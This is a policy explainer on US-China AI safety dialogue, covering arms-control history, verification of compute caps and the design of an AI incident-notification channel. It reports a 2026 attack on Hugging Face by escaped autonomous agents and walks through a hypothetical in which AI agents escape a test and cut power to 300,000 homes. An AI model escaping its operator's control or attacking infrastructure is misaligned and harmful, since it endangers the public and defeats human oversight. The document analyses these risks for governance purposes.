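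In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, former Biden official Chris McGuire says he eventually wants limits on both countries. For now, he supports only a narrow dialogue on safety, alongside export controls tight enough to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China, once that far behind, would accept limits in return for modest ones on the United States, and would comply for fear that Washington would catch it cheating and retaliate. His plan would preserve the American advantage and might eventually produce real limits. But it would take time, and dangerous open-weight models could spread before the lead was wide enough. Chinese leaders might also conclude that the United States cared more about holding China back than about safety.

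### What Chinese experts want to discuss

As late as September, Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue. Xiao thinks this allowed the United States to shape much of the discussion. She proposes a joint working group that would meet regularly to compare test methods, ways of classifying risks, and responsible release practices. In *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Cai Cuihong also supports an exchange on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

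On other subjects, Chinese experts are closer to Triolo. Xiao proposes that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and notify each other of flaws in AI systems, in addition to her voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. Cai and Sun Chenghao both want red lines on AI in nuclear command systems. These ideas would restrain the governments as well as criminals, so they are more ambitious than exchanging technical practices, and harder to agree on.

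The Chinese lists are also longer, including deepfakes, fraud, employment and climate change. Covering these might make early agreement easier but would leave less time for catastrophic risks. Cai herself wants to focus on high-risk issues, and she warns against using AI security to justify restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. That position is compatible with MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange, but not with McGuire's pressure campaign or, probably, with a ban on publishing dangerous weights.

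Loss of control may be the best subject for an early technical session. Sun and Cai both list it, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned in the essay it published before the May summit that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Researchers could compare sandboxes and shutdown tests without asking either government to restrain its hackers or its companies.

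Officials could discuss red lines separately from the technical work. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with specialised subgroups, which would let engineers continue their work while diplomats argued. But separate groups would not protect the technical work from a wider political crisis. China suspended climate talks and several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

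## What does the history of arms control show?

Rival governments have mostly agreed to limit weapons that each could observe from outside the other's territory. They have occasionally admitted inspectors, but only when the inspectors would learn little else of military value. Where neither condition held, they usually failed to agree, or agreed and then could not tell whether the other side was complying. Frontier AI is a difficult case by this standard, although some rules for it would be much easier to check than others.

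### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. This would have simplified inspection because, as Baruch explained in his speech (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), if only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant run by someone else would be an unambiguous warning.

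The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether disarmament or controls should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up controls afterwards. Baruch's order required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans still had the bomb, while Gromyko's required the Americans to give up the bomb without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building one. Neither side changed its position in six months of debate, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with two abstentions, but the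 Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council and it never took effect.

A better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and archive documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that he only wanted to look reasonable while it continued. In November 1946 he even approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

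The plan is still a warning about negotiating from a lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's advantage. Chris McGuire's strategy of widening the American lead before negotiating limits runs this risk. In 1946 the American lead was total, and it did not make Moscow more willing to accept limits.

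### Limits that each side could see for itself

By the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That August the three governments set aside the ban on underground tests and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

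The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers moved their testing underground, and each carried out most of its tests after signing the treaty. The negotiators chose a limit they could verify over one that would have constrained the superpowers more. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. Compliance with a ban on publishing dangerous model weights would be easy to check, for instance, but companies could keep developing the same models in private.

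In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, with 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, allowed each country two sites for missile defences, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two countries limited defences because a country able to shoot down a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration wanted the treaty to serve disarmament, stability and American advantage at once, so two governments can sign the same text for different reasons.

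Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation six years later.

But satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries went on to fit missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limit. A limit on AI chips would have a similar weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip.

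### The INF Treaty, 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were small and mobile, so satellites could lose track of them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories.

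The negotiators made progress once they narrowed the inspections. Each side would list its facilities, let the other visit them at short notice a fixed number of times a year, and accept permanent monitors at one factory. The American monitors went to Votkinsk in the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar. Up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates and checked what came out. A sensor could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Inspectors also had equipment that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

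The INF Treaty was carried out on an unprecedented scale. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the Soviet side declared 133 facilities and destroyed 1,846 missiles, while the American side declared 31 and destroyed 846. Over 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. Both sides took the inspections seriously. By June 1994 each had made all 105 short-notice inspections the treaty had allowed up to then, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

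Better inspection design only partly explains this success. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet leadership came to believe its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary. If she is right, American and Chinese negotiators may have to wait for a political opening even if they have good sensors.

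Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on cheating because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five years between accusation and withdrawal fit that criticism. They are not evidence against inspections, which had stopped long before the accusation, but they suggest that a government also needs to decide in advance how to respond if it catches the other side cheating.

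### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections, partly because the same equipment can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme, using a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

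In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments had no detailed picture of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992. By then, this very large violation had gone on for almost two decades.

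In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to facilities. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would be too weak to catch a country determined to cheat, yet intrusive enough to expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to verify the convention with the help of AI, but he gave no details.

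### How much does an inspection have to reveal?

The American objection to the protocol is an example of what Coe and Vaynman call the trade-off between transparency and security. In their theory, an agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather use the information to attack, or to win the arms race, than keep to the agreement.

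They express the first condition mathematically. Suppose that a secret weapons effort has a chance *p* of succeeding in a given period, and that the other side has a chance *d* of detecting it if it has not yet succeeded. The agreement is worth *V* to the country tempted to cheat, success would bring it a gain of *G*, and the effort would cost *c*. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the country will comply if

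[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *V* ≥ *pG* − *c*.

The left side is the country's expected loss from cheating, which includes the agreement ending if the other side catches it or its new weapon becomes known. The right side is its expected gain. With invented values of 20 for *V*, 100 for *G* and 2 for *c*, an effort with a 10% chance of success requires a detection rate of at least 33%. If the chance of success is 20%, the required rate rises to 88%. The faster a country could cheat successfully, the more closely its rival has to watch it.

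The second condition limits how close the monitoring can be. If monitoring within that limit can't detect cheating often enough to deter it, no agreement is possible, even when both countries would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem well before the nuclear age. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but not their armies or air forces. Limits on those forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because they would have shown how few weapons it had in reserve, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

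In a more tragic example, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors at his palaces and his security service's offices in the 1990s, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons of mass destruction. In fact, he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 and was afraid the visits would help the United States overthrow him, which it was trying to do. A refusal to admit inspectors to a Chinese or American data centre would be just as easy to misread.

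### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. For each of 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves, Vaynman and Volpe asked whether an outsider can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and whether it is confined to a few tasks or spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many other secrets when the technology is widespread.

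| | Confined to a few tasks | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements with little or no inspection: warships |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Governments accept inspections more easily when a technology has few uses, as nuclear technology does. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders cannot judge its purpose without going inside. Governments still accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s West German officials worried that inspections would allow industrial espionage, but they did not mention wider military risks.

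In the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they consider it flawed because nobody can verify it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled which spacecraft counted as weapons, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much.

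The two theories mostly agree, but they explain SALT I differently. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman think the later talks succeeded because satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s both countries launched warheads and spacecraft on the same rockets from similar pads, but by 1972 military missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets did not. Both explanations are probably right, since sharper photographs are of limited use if military and space rockets look identical. They also suggest that AI could be made easier to control either by improving sensors or by adopting rules that make forbidden activity look different from permitted activity. Baruch's plan took the second approach. If companies could carry out large training runs only in registered data centres, a large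 unregistered data centre would be suspicious in itself.

### Applying both theories to AI

If the United States and China agreed to cap the compute used in any one training run, cheating would be tempting, because a secret run might take only months and the developer could copy the finished model to other data centres almost at once. In the formula, *p* would be high and *G* large, so detection would have to be very reliable.

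Neither country could check a limit on AI training without the other's help. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The two uses look alike from outside, as missiles and space rockets did in 1964.

Inspectors with full access could find out whether a developer was obeying a cap on training, but they might also see model weights, training methods and the data of customers, who could include a bank, a drug company and an army in the same building. An American company would fear theft, and China might fear revealing how few advanced chips it has, much as Britain feared showing its empty stores. At present, a cap on training would therefore probably fail both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions.

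The INF Treaty suggests a solution, which is to limit what inspectors learn. A device in a data centre might confirm that a training run stayed below the cap and report nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how companies use thousands of chips. Some use devices, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues believe countries could eventually be confident in the results, but many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. Americans and Chinese could develop them together, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites.

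A ban on publishing dangerous weights would face less of a trade-off, because a breach would be visible without inspectors, like a nuclear test in the atmosphere. A ban on certain military uses of AI would be very hard to check. The software in a weapon may be almost identical to a commercial product, and proving what it does could require opening up the weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control military AI to fail. They recommend that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, because actions are easier to observe than possession of software. An agreement not to use AI agents against power grids would be one example. They acknowledge that a government could then respond only after the damage was done. Waiting until then might be tolerable for a brief power cut, but not for an epidemic.

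### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

AI shares some features with nuclear weapons and others with biological ones:

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Missiles, and the large plants that make bomb material | Very few, since laboratories use ordinary equipment | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Private ownership | Governments own the weapons; some power plants are private | Companies and universities own much of the equipment | Companies own most models and data centres |
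| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Months |
| Ease of copying | Very hard without rare material | Microbes multiply, but the work takes skill | Very easy for anyone with the weights |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Medicine, farming and industry | Potentially every part of the economy |

Critics have good reasons to doubt the comparison with nuclear arms control. Cold War governments owned the weapons they negotiated over, and those weapons changed slowly enough for talks to keep up. Fujimoto and Benz add that inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts on both sides accepted. There is no equivalent measurement of what an AI model might do.

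*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a study from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, raises a deeper objection. It finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Cold War agreements fit this pattern. After 1963 the superpowers could still test nuclear weapons underground, and after 1987 they could still launch nuclear missiles from ships, aircraft and bases at home. Countries that gave up biological weapons often had nuclear ones, or an ally that did. If advanced AI is as powerful as its developers expect, a government that gave it up would have no substitute.

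Supporters of the comparison reply that AI has a physical bottleneck. CyberScoop, a cyber security news site, notes that data and algorithms are essentially impossible to control, but that only a handful of companies build the chips needed for the most advanced models. On this view, chips have the same role in AI control as enriched uranium and plutonium have in nuclear control. Inspectors can count chips, and the largest training runs need many thousands of them.

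Counting chips, much as inspectors account for bomb material, is a good way to monitor large-scale training, but it works poorly for almost everything else. Bomb material has few peaceful uses, while a chip that trains a dangerous model can also be used to forecast the weather. A count therefore shows how much computing a country could do but not what the chips are being used for. It also does nothing to control finished models, which are more comparable to biological weapons because people can copy them and often run them on far fewer chips than it took to train them.

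The objection about substitutes is strongest against a cap on AI development as a whole, and weaker against narrower rules. A company barred from publishing a dangerous model could still sell access to it, and a government that kept humans in charge of nuclear launches could still use AI to analyse satellite images. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it does not hold, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

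### China's record

China has joined most of the major multilateral treaties, but it has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces. In 1963 it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly. It tested its first bomb the following year and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has inspectors. It has signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests but, like the United States, has not ratified it. China publicly favours more verification of the ban on biological weapons than the United States does, and calls for a return to the verification negotiations that collapsed in 2001.

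China has refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear arsenals. Trump tried to bring it into three-way talks during his first term, and China answered that the two countries with about 90% of the world's warheads should make deep cuts first. In August 2025 its Foreign Ministry called three-way talks "neither reasonable nor realistic". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China did hold arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, but it suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

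Vaynman and Volpe think China is unwilling to consider limits until it catches up. China also has a security reason for secrecy. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile. An enemy that learned where the warheads were would have a much better chance of destroying a small arsenal than a large one, so inspections would be more dangerous for China than for the United States.

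China could raise the same objections to a limit on compute. It would see a freeze at current levels as a promise to stay behind, and it might want to keep the number of its chips as secret as the location of its warheads. It would have less reason to object to tests of its companies' models, because the companies already publish most of those models. It might also find it easier to accept a limit based on what a model can do, such as help someone make a new biological weapon, than one based on how much computing power each country has.

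## Would a channel for AI incidents work in a crisis?

Warning the US about an AI accident would require much less of China than limiting its compute, because a warning need not reveal how many chips the country has. Whether the incident channel would work in a crisis depends mainly on who has the authority to use it. When earlier lines between Washington and Beijing failed, it was usually because Chinese leaders had chosen not to talk or had not yet decided what to say, and rarely because of the equipment. The new channel would be more likely to work if duty officers on both sides could exchange a first warning without waiting for their leaders.

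### What the governments have announced

Each government has published one sentence about the channel, stating that they agreed to establish it. Bessent had proposed it on 20 September as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that he did not explain how it would work. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced the agreement, the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as a system Washington had yet to propose. The presidents probably agreed to have a channel and left its design to later talks.

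In November, Bessent said that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. As he described it, the country whose model caused the incident would send the warning, and it is unclear whether the affected country could use the channel to ask questions. As of 17 November, EconoTimes found nothing public about who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has announced a deadline for sending an alert.

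Staffing may be the hardest of these to settle. The US Treasury leads the dialogue, but a different department would investigate an attack on a power grid. In China, the Commerce Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the internet regulator and the armed forces would each have part of the information.

### Three Cold War models

The United States and the Soviet Union built three systems that the new channel could copy. They differ mainly in who does the talking.

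| | Hotline (1963) | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | AI incident channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | Leaders | Ships' captains and naval officers | Duty officers | Not announced |
| What prompts a message | Anything a leader considers urgent | Close encounters and dangerous exercises | Events listed in agreements, such as missile launches | A "serious" incident, not yet defined |
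| How fast | Minutes, plus time for translation | Signals at once, and three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises | Varies, but at least 24 hours before a long-range missile launch | No deadline announced |
| What follows | Leaders decide | The navies review incidents every year | Varies by agreement | Not announced |

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the US and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his messages by telegraph runner, and Lawfare quotes him recalling that he prayed the runner wouldn't stop to chat with a girl. The hotline that followed was a teletype link rather than a telephone, so each leader could write in his own language and had time to think before replying. Operators tested the link every hour.

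The closest precedent for an AI warning is the use of the Washington-Moscow hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to the scene and told Moscow over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have seen American warplanes heading towards the fighting and had to guess why.

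The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with trouble at a lower level. American and Soviet ships had often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The two navies banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, agreed on signals for manoeuvres, and met each year to review incidents. For AI, the equivalent would be regular contact between the engineers and cyber agencies who would have to stop an escaped agent.

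The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in the State Department and the Russian defence ministry, are probably the best model for a first warning of an AI incident. Their staff work day and night and exchange standard notices, so a message doesn't need a leader's attention. In 2013 the two governments added serious cyber incidents to the centres' work. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia continued to deny interfering, which shows that even a reliable channel can't make the other side admit anything.

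It is hard to know how much any of these systems reduced the danger. *Call Me Maybe*, a study for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, finds little empirical evidence on whether hotlines work. Crises are rare, and nobody can rerun one without the hotline. But a channel is cheap, so even a small chance of preventing a war would justify it.

### Why earlier US-China lines failed

The two countries have agreed on several crisis lines since the 1990s, but according to War on the Rocks, Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. Washington has also failed to ask questions when it should have. In 1950 it received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but it did not ask Beijing whether the warnings were serious.

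In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The two countries had agreed on a presidential hotline the year before, but American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. American officials spent hours trying to find someone in Beijing who would talk to them, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. A large part of the problem was probably that officers on Hainan had the facts and diplomats had the job of dealing with the Americans, but only the top leaders could decide on China's position. The two governments also blamed each other's pilots, so a quick call might not have settled much.

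The failure in 2022 was a political choice. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China cancelled calls between regional commanders, talks on defence policy, and the two militaries' regular meetings on safety at sea. It did this while holding large exercises around Taiwan, when an accident was more likely. Most of this contact did not resume until 2024.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China declined, although a defence telephone link had existed since 2008. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

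The balloon incident also shows that one side may not believe the other's explanation. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, but it said so only after the Americans had made the balloon's presence public, and few people in Washington believed it. American officials later concluded that it was a spy balloon, but that the wind might have carried it off its intended path. Washington might also disbelieve a Chinese statement that an AI agent had escaped by accident, even if it were true.

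Better equipment would therefore have changed little in these cases. Beijing has had a reason to avoid crisis lines, since many past incidents involved American ships and aircraft near China's coast. Some Chinese officials have compared the lines to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver to speed. This argument is weaker for AI, because an accident could start in either country and China would want to hear about an American one.

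China also seems more willing to send routine technical notices than to take an angry phone call. In September 2024 it notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific, although it had suspended formal arms control talks. This is only one case, and China chose the timing of the test, but it suggests that a written notice from a duty officer is more likely to work than a call between ministers.

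### Would the Hugging Face incident have counted?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Lim and Kok attribute to an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, is a useful test of where to set the threshold. It was the kind of escape the channel is meant for, but the agents came from one American company and attacked another based in the United States. There is no public evidence that they damaged anything in China.

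If governments only had to report damage in the other country, Washington would have had nothing to report. If they had to report incidents that "could threaten national security", as Bessent described it in September, officials could have argued either way about whether this one qualified. If the test were whether agents had escaped their operator's control and could reach the other country's networks, Washington would probably have had to warn Beijing, at least until OpenAI had accounted for all the agents.

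The last of these thresholds is the most useful, because a warning that arrives after the damage does little good. It would also produce more false alarms and require a government to admit to failures that might never become public. The two governments could reduce both problems by using two classes of message, an urgent alert for agents not yet contained and a routine notice for those already contained. Sun Chenghao also recommends classifying incidents in advance, and wants the channel to include designated contacts and emergency procedures.

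For urgent incidents, the two governments could borrow wording from a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" would be especially useful for AI, because it lets a government send a warning before it knows the cause.

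### A power cut, hour by hour

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents attack an American power network, and even the company does not know whether a person ordered the attack. Without a working channel, the first 12 hours might go like this.

| Hour | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents escape from an overnight test, and nobody notices. | The agents enter a regional power company's computers. |
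| 1 | An alarm wakes an engineer, who shuts down the agents she can find. | Power fails in 300,000 homes. |
| 2 | The company finds that the order to attack came from an employee's account. He does not answer his phone. | Investigators trace the attack to the Chinese company's servers. |
| 4 | The company reports to a regulator. | Officials suspect the Chinese government and begin to prepare a response. |
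| 6 | Ministries argue about what to tell Washington. | The president asks whether this is the start of a larger attack. |
| 12 | Police find the employee, who denies giving the order. | The president has to decide whether to retaliate. |

The American suspicion would be reasonable. In 2024, US agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a conflict, which China denies. It could take the Chinese side days to find out whether the employee gave the order, a thief used his account, or an AI agent wrote the instruction itself.

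The channel between the two governments can be no faster than the company's report to its government. Chinese rules from November 2025 give most network operators up to four hours to report a serious incident, though the rules mainly concern networks inside China. California allows AI developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lim and Kok note that the private sector has no role in the proposed system. Before the September talks, Washington had floated a role for it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters report. AI companies in both countries would be asked to police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Companies could then help each other stop an agent before their governments had responded. But a company that fears a lawsuit has reason to stay quiet,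 so companies should have to tell their governments at the same time as they tell each other.

If the company reported within an hour of finding the problem, a Chinese duty officer could send a first message by hour 3:

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | AI agents left a company's test and may be attacking American power networks. |
| How to recognise them | A list of the network addresses they use |
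| What the sender has done | The company has stopped 40 of about 60 agents. |
| What the sender does not know | Where the other 20 are, and whether a person ordered the attack |
| What would help | The addresses of any agents that the Americans find |
| Next message | In two hours, even if there is no news |

The admission of ignorance is important because if Beijing declared at hour 3 that nobody had ordered the attack, and the employee confessed at hour 12, Washington would have less reason to believe anything else Beijing sent. The message should also allow for requests for help. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use the models against an attack.

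Some emergencies would leave no time to use a channel. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that governments might have only minutes to judge an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. They also wanted to put nuclear systems off limits and require human control over consequential cyberattacks, as The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports. The off-limits rule matters more than the hotline here, because a warning that takes three hours to send would arrive too late.

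### Why a government might stay silent, or not be believed

A government might withhold a warning to avoid blame, to protect a company's secrets, or because it feared the other side would respond with sanctions. It might also suspect that its own intelligence service was responsible and want to find out before writing anything down. The receiving government would know that the sender could be falsely blaming an AI for a deliberate attack. It might also worry that the warning was a trick to make it disconnect important systems.

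A calculation with invented numbers shows which messages American officials should believe. Suppose they initially think there is a 30% chance that an incident is a deliberate attack. They expect Beijing to send a detailed warning after 60% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, because the details would help the United States stop the attack.

| What Washington receives | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
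|---|---|
| A detailed warning | 7% |
| No warning | 49% |
| A bare denial, equally likely in either case | 30% |

The detailed warning is convincing because an attacker who sent it would be helping the Americans stop the attack. If they block the listed addresses and the attack weakens, they have evidence that at least part of the message was true. An attacker could still give up a few agents to protect the rest, so the evidence would not be conclusive.

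A more reliable channel would also make silence more alarming. If Beijing came to send detailed warnings after 95% of accidents, silence would raise the estimated chance of a deliberate attack to 89%. But Beijing might be silent only because the company had not noticed the escape. The victim should therefore be able to ask a question through the channel, and the other side should have to acknowledge it quickly, even if it has no answer yet.

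### Formats and rehearsals

Much of the delay in the scenario comes from deciding what to write and who may approve it. A fixed format would settle most of this in advance. Officials could agree on the Chinese and English terms, and leaders could authorise duty officers to send the first message once they have the basic facts. Diplomats could argue about responsibility later, in separate messages.

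Rivals find it harder to communicate and negotiate during a war, and even in the period before one, according to the strategist Thomas Schelling, cited in Miller's (2020) history of hotlines. They would therefore do better to agree on definitions while relations are calm. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the United States and China have yet to agree on which incidents to report and how each should react to a report.

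Rehearsals would show whether the arrangements work. The two sides could send test messages every day and practise a full incident twice a year, with company engineers taking part. They might discover that a duty officer could not reach the right regulator at night, or that they understood "contained" differently. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

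Exercises can't make a leader answer a call, and China could suspend them after another dispute over Taiwan, as it suspended the maritime meetings in 2022. A written system would make these problems less harmful. The American defence secretary's call in 2023 depended on his Chinese counterpart answering, but a duty officer can receive a list of network addresses and pass it to engineers even while the two governments are refusing to speak.

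## How could each side check what the other's data centres are doing?

American and Chinese inspectors could count the chips in each other's declared data centres, install cameras and interview staff as soon as both governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In experiments published in 2026, researchers detected most hidden training on machines with one to eight chips, but they have not yet tested their methods in a working data centre.

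### What an inspector has to establish

Suppose the two governments cap the compute used in any one training run, and require companies to declare their large data centres and what they run there. An inspector then needs evidence that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the cap, and that the chips did nothing else. A company could also break the cap in a data centre it had never declared, and detecting that requires other methods. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will look for the weakest check, so a very reliable test of declared work is of little use if nobody looks for undeclared work.

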